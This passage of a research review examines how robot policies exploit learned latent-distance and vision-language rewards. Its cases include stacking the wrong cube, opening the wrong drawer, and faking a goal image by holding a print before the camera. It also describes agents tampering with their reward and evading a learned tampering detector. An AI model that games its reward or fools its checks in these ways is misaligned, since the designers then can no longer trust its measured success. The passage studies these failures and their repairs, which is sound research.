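Luo and colleagues tried it on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was, so training should favour that position. If a near-red decoy is in that position, the robot should stack the wrong cube more often after training. With a blue decoy, colour mattered more than position. When training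 mixed both decoys, the average reward therefore favoured the target's position.

| Target position | Decoy | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The researchers made all three predictions before training. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, including both tasks and the repair described below, and seven of them were made in advance.

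The test may give the wrong answer if the designer misjudges which outcomes the policy can trade for one another. On the drawer task, the researchers compared wrong-drawer failures with all episodes, but on the stacking task they compared wrong stacks only with correct stacks. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes 0.34, so the drawer version of the test would have wrongly predicted an increase.

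### Putting the other objects back

The proposed fix stops rewarding the policy for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each episode, the simulator returns those objects to their starting positions, renders the eight frames again, and gives them to Robometer, so an opened upper drawer appears untouched. Training on this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

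Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved didn't help either, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Moving objects back before rendering resembles Wang and colleagues' removal of the arm from images, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects.

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

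| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the re-rendered reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 points more common with Robometer than with true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The learned behavior therefore carried over to the real cabinet, although the size of the effect there is uncertain.

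### The same experiment with a cosine reward

One part of the study used a true latent similarity. LIV, an image-language model, scores the last frame by its cosine similarity to the instruction. Luo and colleagues used it in the restricted setting with the 24 noise sequences. Averaged over the four runs on the stacking task with a blue decoy, the results were:

| Policy | Cosine | Correct stacks | Wrong stacks |
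|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.170 | 32% | 28% |
| Trained on LIV | −0.163 | 6% | 69% |
| Trained on true success | −0.177 | 88% | 7% |

Training on the cosine reward raised it but nearly eliminated success, while training on true success solved the task and lowered the cosine reward. Poor optimization can't explain this, because the policy that solved the task got less cosine reward than the one that stacked the wrong cube. If the goal had been a photograph of the correct stack, an exact match would still have scored highest, but when the goal is a sentence, the correct outcome isn't guaranteed to score highest.

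The same four policies, however, showed no clear increase in wrong stacks when tested with the near-red decoy, and none of six LIV runs on the drawer task showed a clear increase in wrong outcomes. The cosine changes on the stacking task were all less than 0.01, but they were enough to steer the choice between cubes.

### High reward without a single success

In the drawer study, Robometer training at least raised the success rate. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the policy never completed the task in five training runs, even though the predicted reward rose to a high level. The robot had to fit a nut onto a peg. The researchers gave another learned scorer, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, the video so far and an instruction, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The model's answer was often yes as soon as the robot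 picked up the nut.

Their repair, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins. A person supplies three to ten demonstrations and marks when each one succeeds. The method cuts every demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive moments, so most show an unfinished task. A second model sees examples of wrong judgements and proposes a new wording. Demo2Reward keeps the wording if it improves

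(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of successful clips judged correctly)

In a task where the robot had to move a can, the model given the original wording accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all successful ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best wording, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of successful ones, for a score of about 1.007. A wording that made the model reject every clip would score 1, almost as much, so the search can get stuck on such a wording. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

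The new wordings often describe visible details, such as the nut being "a gray circular object". Some work even though they are false, such as one that calls a blue stick red. Policies trained with the new wordings did better on several simulated tasks. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original wording and matched the rate from training on a hand-written success test.

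The demonstrations show people or scripted controllers doing the right task, so the unfinished clips contain no wrong-object failures. Demo2Reward can learn that picking up the nut isn't enough, but it has no examples showing that opening the upper drawer is wrong.

Larger models haven't removed the problem, as Rocamonde and colleagues had hoped they would. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that policies quickly learned to exploit rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, general-purpose models since replaced by newer versions. They trained a much smaller scorer on recordings that included failed attempts and expert videos with short stretches reversed, so that it would lower its score when progress was undone. With this scorer as their only reward, robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks, compared with fewer than 10 with strong alternatives.

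### Close to the goal embedding but not finished

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) again uses latent distance, but adds a learned scorer. It represents each scene as a graph of objects and the distances between them. The graph omits the robot, which prevents the arm-matching seen in LEXA. An encoder turns the graph into an embedding z, and the goal ḡ is the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames.

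The researchers remark that several states may lie close to the goal in this space and still fail the task. They therefore train a small classifier to estimate the probability p that an embedding shows a finished task. Its positive examples come from the last 3% of each demonstration and its negative examples from the rest. The full reward is

r = −‖z − ḡ‖ + 5 · 1[p ≥ τ]

where τ is a threshold chosen on separate data. The distance guides the robot towards the goal, and the bonus rewards it for finishing. GoalLadder had tried to get a similar effect by making its reward rise steeply near the goal.

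Protopapa and colleagues tested the bonus on a simulated task in which the robot has to open a box and put two shoes in it. Each stage had its own policy and its own goal embedding:

| Reward | Open the box | First shoe | Second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance and true success bonus | 100% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Distance and learned bonus | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95% | 81.5% |

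The learned bonus appears to beat the true one, but results with the true bonus varied widely across the five training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. The large gain over distance alone fits the researchers' remark about states near the goal but doesn't prove it, because they don't report how close the failed attempts came to the goal embedding. The distance may instead have been too weak a guide for placing a shoe precisely.

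The classifier uses the same embedding as the distance, so it can't recover details that the encoder has dropped. Its negative examples are earlier moments of successful demonstrations, so, as in Demo2Reward, none of them show a robot finishing the wrong task.

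## What the cases share, and whether latent rewards avoid wireheading

A latent reward depends on a chain that runs from the physical state through the image and its embedding to the distance from the goal. The cases differ in which link broke and in how researchers found out:

| Case | What broke | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's proposal | State to image: an agent can fake its observations | Theory | Utility computed on a learned world model |
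| RIG and its successors | Embedding to distance: the arm can outweigh the puck | Trained policies | Images without the arm, or a separate vector for each object |
| Retrained autoencoders | Embedding to distance: equally good models disagree | Proofs and measurements | Distances measured through the decoder |
| LEXA | Embedding to distance: the arm outweighs the objects | Trained policies | Temporal distance |
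| Hierarchical agents | Image to embedding: the encoder changes and stored goals go out of date | Trained policies | Penalties or smoothing that slow the change |
| LeWorldModel on SLIM | Image to embedding: the pusher and objects are missing | Planner and probes | A loss that recovers the robot's action |
| TwoRoom | Embedding to distance: the distance levels off | Planner | Temporal distance, decoded position or a graph |
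| Push-T and Cube | Embedding to distance, and sometimes prediction | Planner and measurements | Losses based on measured physical quantities |
| Vision-language rewards | Image to score: some wrong outcomes score about as well as right ones | Trained policies | Unnamed objects put back before scoring, or reworded instructions |

Five of the nine faults lie mainly between the embedding and the distance, where a probe can miss them.

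### From planners to trained policies

Much of the 2026 evidence concerns planners with frozen encoders, and in those experiments no agent learns from the distance as a reward. Freezing the encoder makes failures easier to diagnose, as in Singh's TwoRoom tests, but a policy trained on the same distance might fail in different places.

One reason is that a planner scores predicted embeddings, while RIG computes its rewards from real images. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* proves a condition that separates the two sources of error. Let c be the physical distance between a plan's outcome and the goal. Suppose the encoder stretches physical distances by a factor of at least μ and at most L, and the predicted embedding is off by at most ε. The planner is then certain to prefer a good plan to a bad one if

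μ·c_bad > L·c_good + 2ε

If μ = 1, L = 3 and ε = 3, a plan that leaves the block 2 cm from its mark is certain to beat only plans that leave it more than 12 cm away. With perfect predictions (ε = 0), this threshold drops to 6 cm. The remaining uncertainty comes from the encoder, so it also affects a policy trained on real images.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how much each source matters. They ran 300 action sequences from the same starting state in a simulator and ranked them by the real error at the end. They compared this ranking with rankings by latent distance from the predicted outcome and from the encoded image of the real outcome. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. On a task with a two-jointed arm, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.98. On Cube, both were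 close to zero for LeWorldModel and for the four other kinds of model they tested.

On Push-T, then, a policy trained on real images would get a much better signal than the planner does. On Cube, it would start with almost the same uninformative signal as the planner. It might explore more widely than these 300 sequences, though, since they all came from the last round of one planner's search. LEXA's achiever falls in between, because it trains on outcomes its world model predicts.

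A policy also maximizes reward over a whole episode, whereas the TwoRoom planner simulates only 25 steps and can get stuck beside the doorway. Suppose the penalty is 18 per step beside the doorway, 20 per step for the ten steps it takes to get through, and zero after that. Over 100 steps, the total penalty is 1,800 for waiting and 200 for going through. The failure could therefore be milder for a policy, provided that exploration gets it through the door at least occasionally.

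On the other hand, training can find and reinforce tricks that a planner would rarely sample. A planner with a fixed cost function can choose a wrong outcome, but it doesn't get better at reaching it. SMORL's arm learned through training to be mistaken for the puck. Luo and colleagues also ran Robometer training on a second drawer policy, which had already learned from both RoboReward-8B and Robometer, and tested it on the same scenes before and after. Over five training runs, 302 episodes that had failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer became successes, and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

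The planner studies are therefore good evidence that latent distance ranks outcomes in the wrong order, but weaker evidence about how often a trained policy would reach the wrong outcomes.

### When a smaller error makes a worse plan

Prediction error is a poor guide to which part of a planner needs fixing. Min and colleagues split it into a shift that all candidate plans share and errors in the differences between plans. If zⱼ is the real outcome of plan j, pⱼ is the predicted one, and a bar marks the average over K plans, then

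(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

Suppose the latent space is a line with the goal at 0, and two plans really end at 1 and 3. A model that predicts 6 and 8 has a mean squared error of 25 but ranks the plans correctly. A model that predicts 2.5 and 1.5 has an error of only 2.25 and ranks them the wrong way round. (A shared shift can also reverse the order, if it carries the predictions past the goal.)

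Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four tasks, and the shared shift made up most of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations. But in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between plans improved the choice of plans more than correcting only the shift, even though it left a larger total error. These corrections used the real outcomes, so they are useful for diagnosis, but a robot could not apply them.

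Better rankings don't guarantee better behaviour either. *Decision-Metric Alignment* trained LeWorldModel with an inverse-dynamics loss, which raised the rank correlation between latent and real costs on Push-T from 0.28 to 0.42 and the success rate from 49% to 64%. Adding a second loss, in which a small network had to infer the demonstrator's next action from the current and goal embeddings, left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.41 but raised success to 93%. Probe scores hardly differed between the versions. By contrast, when Min and colleagues retrained predictors with new losses, some of their error measures improved, but they could not confirm any gain in planning success over ordinary training for the same number of steps.

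### A photograph before the camera

All these faults can occur while the camera shows the scene accurately. To test for wireheading, suppose the robot can hold a print of the goal photograph in front of the lens. The camera then records exactly the goal image, although the block is still not at its target position.

Everitt and colleagues note that the camera in such a case still works normally, recording whatever is in front of it. They count the print as tampering because it changes how the image relates to the facts the task depends on. They add that an agent has some reason to leave its observations alone if it needs them to choose its actions. This reason is weak with a goal image, because once the print is up, the reward is at its maximum and the robot only has to keep still. The reason disappears if the policy has its own camera and a separate camera supplies the reward.

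RIG fails the test with any encoder because its reward depends only on the current image. Two physically different states now have the same embedding, so μ in the condition above is zero and no plan is certain to be ranked correctly.

LEXA's world model has a memory, so its state could still record that the block is off the mark after the print goes up. The cosine reward compares this state with one inferred from the goal photograph alone, so a record of the print may make the match imperfect and lower the reward. But actually moving the block to the mark also leaves a history that the goal state lacks, and the comparison gives the block no special weight. Whether the print scored better or worse than moving the block would depend on how training happened to arrange the states.

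The temporal reward, which worked better for moving objects, uses the image embedding that the model predicts from its state, not the memory. An accurate model predicts that a raised print will look like the goal, so the estimated number of remaining steps is close to zero. Improving the world model would make this reward easier to exploit, because the achiever could practise lifting the print in imagination.

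LeWorldModel encodes one frame at a time, and its planner minimizes the distance from the predicted final embedding to g. If the training recordings showed a robot lifting prints, the predictor could learn that this leads to g, and no other plan would end closer to g. If they didn't, the planner probably wouldn't find this plan, but only because the model had never encountered it. The predictor also reads at most three recent embeddings, so once the print has filled the frame in all three, its input contains no information about the table.

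An agent can pass this test only if its reward is computed from its history. If its training data include prints being put up and later taken down, its beliefs can keep track of the block behind the print, like the diamond behind the taped-on fakes. But the belief state may also represent what the camera currently shows. A reward function based on that part would reward the print, and a goal photograph alone doesn't indicate which part the designer meant.

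Current robot systems often respond to an image of an object as if it were the object. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put mirrors around the workspace of five robot policies, one of which used GPT-6 Astra to operate the robot. The policies succeeded in 61% to 73% of trials without mirrors. With mirrors, success fell by 11 to 57 percentage points, averaged over three mirror arrangements, and some robots reached for reflections. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, the researchers tested two of the policies with plain panels of the same shape. Between 50% and 88% of the failures that occurred only with the mirror involved no contact with mirror or panel.

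Another sensor can help. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PointVLA*, replaced a detergent bottle on a conveyor belt with a screen showing its photograph. The two looked much alike from the robot's overhead camera, but the system, which also receives three-dimensional measurements of the scene, could tell them apart. It would presumably notice a flat print too, though the measurements help only if the reward uses them. Neither study trained a robot on a latent reward, so both are evidence only about how robots represent what they see.

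### Experiments in which agents can tamper

A limited literature search found no experiment in which a deep agent could tamper with its camera images while training on the distance to a goal embedding. The nearest robot example is from 2017. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts how a gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Its reward came from people's judgements of video clips.

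Deep RL agents do learn to tamper with other kinds of reward. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world where an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks stores its reward. The agent can push the blocks. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that could not tamper with its reward.

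Their solution separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If the action it carries out pushes the blocks, the false rating is credited to the other, unrelated action, so training doesn't specifically reinforce pushing. The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. The best version tampered in 6% of episodes, as often as the agent whose reward was out of reach, and had a return of 13.7. But the method needs a supervisor who can rate individual actions, and goal images are supposed to make such a supervisor unnecessary.

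Uesato and colleagues also tried penalizing the standard agent with a network trained to detect tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes. Methods that guard a latent reward with a learned classifier could fail the same way, since the policy trains against the classifier too.

An agent may tamper even when doing the task would earn more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, it earns a reward for reducing three internal needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the reward is the fall in the sum of their squares, so it can total at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per episode. One extra action sets all the needs to zero.

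Pressing reset once or twice and also finishing the task earns a reward of at least 1.46 in every layout checked, so the best policy finishes the task. Yet standard agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs when they could reset their needs, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. In one of the settings, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success in every run. A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automatic search to choose the internal rewards. Adding the reset action cut the average success rate over training from 83% to 14%.

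These needs aren't latent distances, but the result shows a limit of Hibbard's proof about the delusion box. The proof covers an agent that makes the best choices under a correct model, and a learning algorithm that hasn't found the best policy may behave differently.

The closest test of a belief-based reward is *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Its main environment has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can freeze any particle it sees. An earlier method, which rewarded the agent for making its observations predictable, often led it to stay in the empty room, where it saw nothing unexpected.

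Rhinehart and colleagues instead computed rewards from a world model's beliefs. One of their rewards is

r = E[log q̄(z)]

where the average is over the agent's current belief about the hidden state z, and q̄ is its average belief during the episode so far. If a particle could be in any of ten cells, and the agent stays equally unsure throughout, the reward is log(1/10) ≈ −2.3. If the particle sits frozen in a known cell, the reward is log 1 = 0. Hiding no longer pays, because the agent's uncertainty about the particles stays with it. With an added bonus that encouraged exploration or information gathering, agents learned to find the particles and freeze them.

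This supports part of Hibbard's argument, since an agent rewarded on its beliefs had a reason to look at the world. But the world model first had to represent the particles, and a separate exploring policy collected the data for that. In a shooting game, agents trained on the reward above without a bonus shot the monsters in view, then turned back and forth over the cleared area, where they saw few other monsters. The agents also had no goal image, and they could look away but couldn't fake what they saw, so the experiment doesn't show how a belief-based reward would handle the print.

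### Do latent rewards realize Hibbard's idea?

There is a reasonable case that latent rewards partly avoid wireheading. Hibbard wanted an agent to learn a model from data first and then apply the designer's specification to it. LeWorldModel learns an encoder and a predictor without any task, while DINO-WM learns only a predictor, on top of an existing encoder. With both, the user supplies a goal photograph afterwards, and the planner evaluates outcomes using the learned representation. A good encoder can also ignore some irrelevant changes in the image, such as a passing shadow, so a latent reward need not follow the raw pixels closely. If the encoder is frozen, the agent can't raise its reward by changing it.

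The objection is that these systems use a learned model but don't compute utility on the state of the world. Hibbard's utility depends on the agent's whole history, including the act of lifting the print, whereas RIG's reward depends only on the latest image. LeWorldModel predicts embeddings of future images and scores those. It therefore resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which gains by faking the observation that signals success.

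The objection is decisive for rewards that compare single-frame embeddings. RIG's reward, LEXA's temporal reward and LeWorldModel's planning cost are observation-based rewards in another form, and the print would defeat all of them. LEXA's cosine reward and the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues used to locate a hidden puck come closer to Hibbard's idea because they use some history. Neither can distinguish a print from the scene it shows, unless training happens to provide a way to do so.

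This verdict concerns what the rewards would encourage if the agent could tamper. Most of the failures in the table were not wireheading. When LEXA's arm matched its goal pose and ignored the blocks, the camera showed the blocks accurately, but the reward gave them too little weight, so even a perfect belief state wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### What the repairs ask of the designer

Several repairs use measurements of the physical state during training. SCALE fits latent distances to distances in listed variables, both PhyLatent and Hara and Suzuki train the model to reveal such variables, and Singh's probe converts embeddings into positions. Latent goals can still be useful when training needs these measurements. A laboratory or simulator can measure positions once, and the robot can then pursue many different goals using only a camera, without the designer writing a reward for each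 task.

The designer still has to choose what to measure, and a mistake there affects every task. If the list covers only the positions of the gripper and a plate, but the job is to wipe the plate clean, these losses don't make the dirt count. The weights matter too. Hara and Suzuki's stacking robot got better at placing its gripper but worse at moving cubes when training emphasized the gripper. Removing the arm from images also requires deciding what is irrelevant. So does putting unnamed objects back before scoring, although the instruction mostly determines which objects those are.

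Other repairs need no measurements of the physical state, but they rely on other assumptions. Inverse-dynamics losses favour information that reveals the robot's actions, which is why Strohm and colleagues recovered the pusher more easily than the objects. The second loss in *Decision-Metric Alignment* favours information that helps predict a demonstrator's next action, so it depends on demonstrations of suitable tasks. Temporal distance gives more weight to changes that take longer, so it would give little weight to a quick final step, such as pressing a switch.

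Training on measured state doesn't protect against the print either. Singh's probe learned from true positions, but on a robot it would read the block's position from the camera image. If that image shows only a print of the finished table, the probe will report that the block is on its mark. To guard against this, the robot would need other information while it works, such as a memory of lifting the print or a second sensor that the print doesn't cover.
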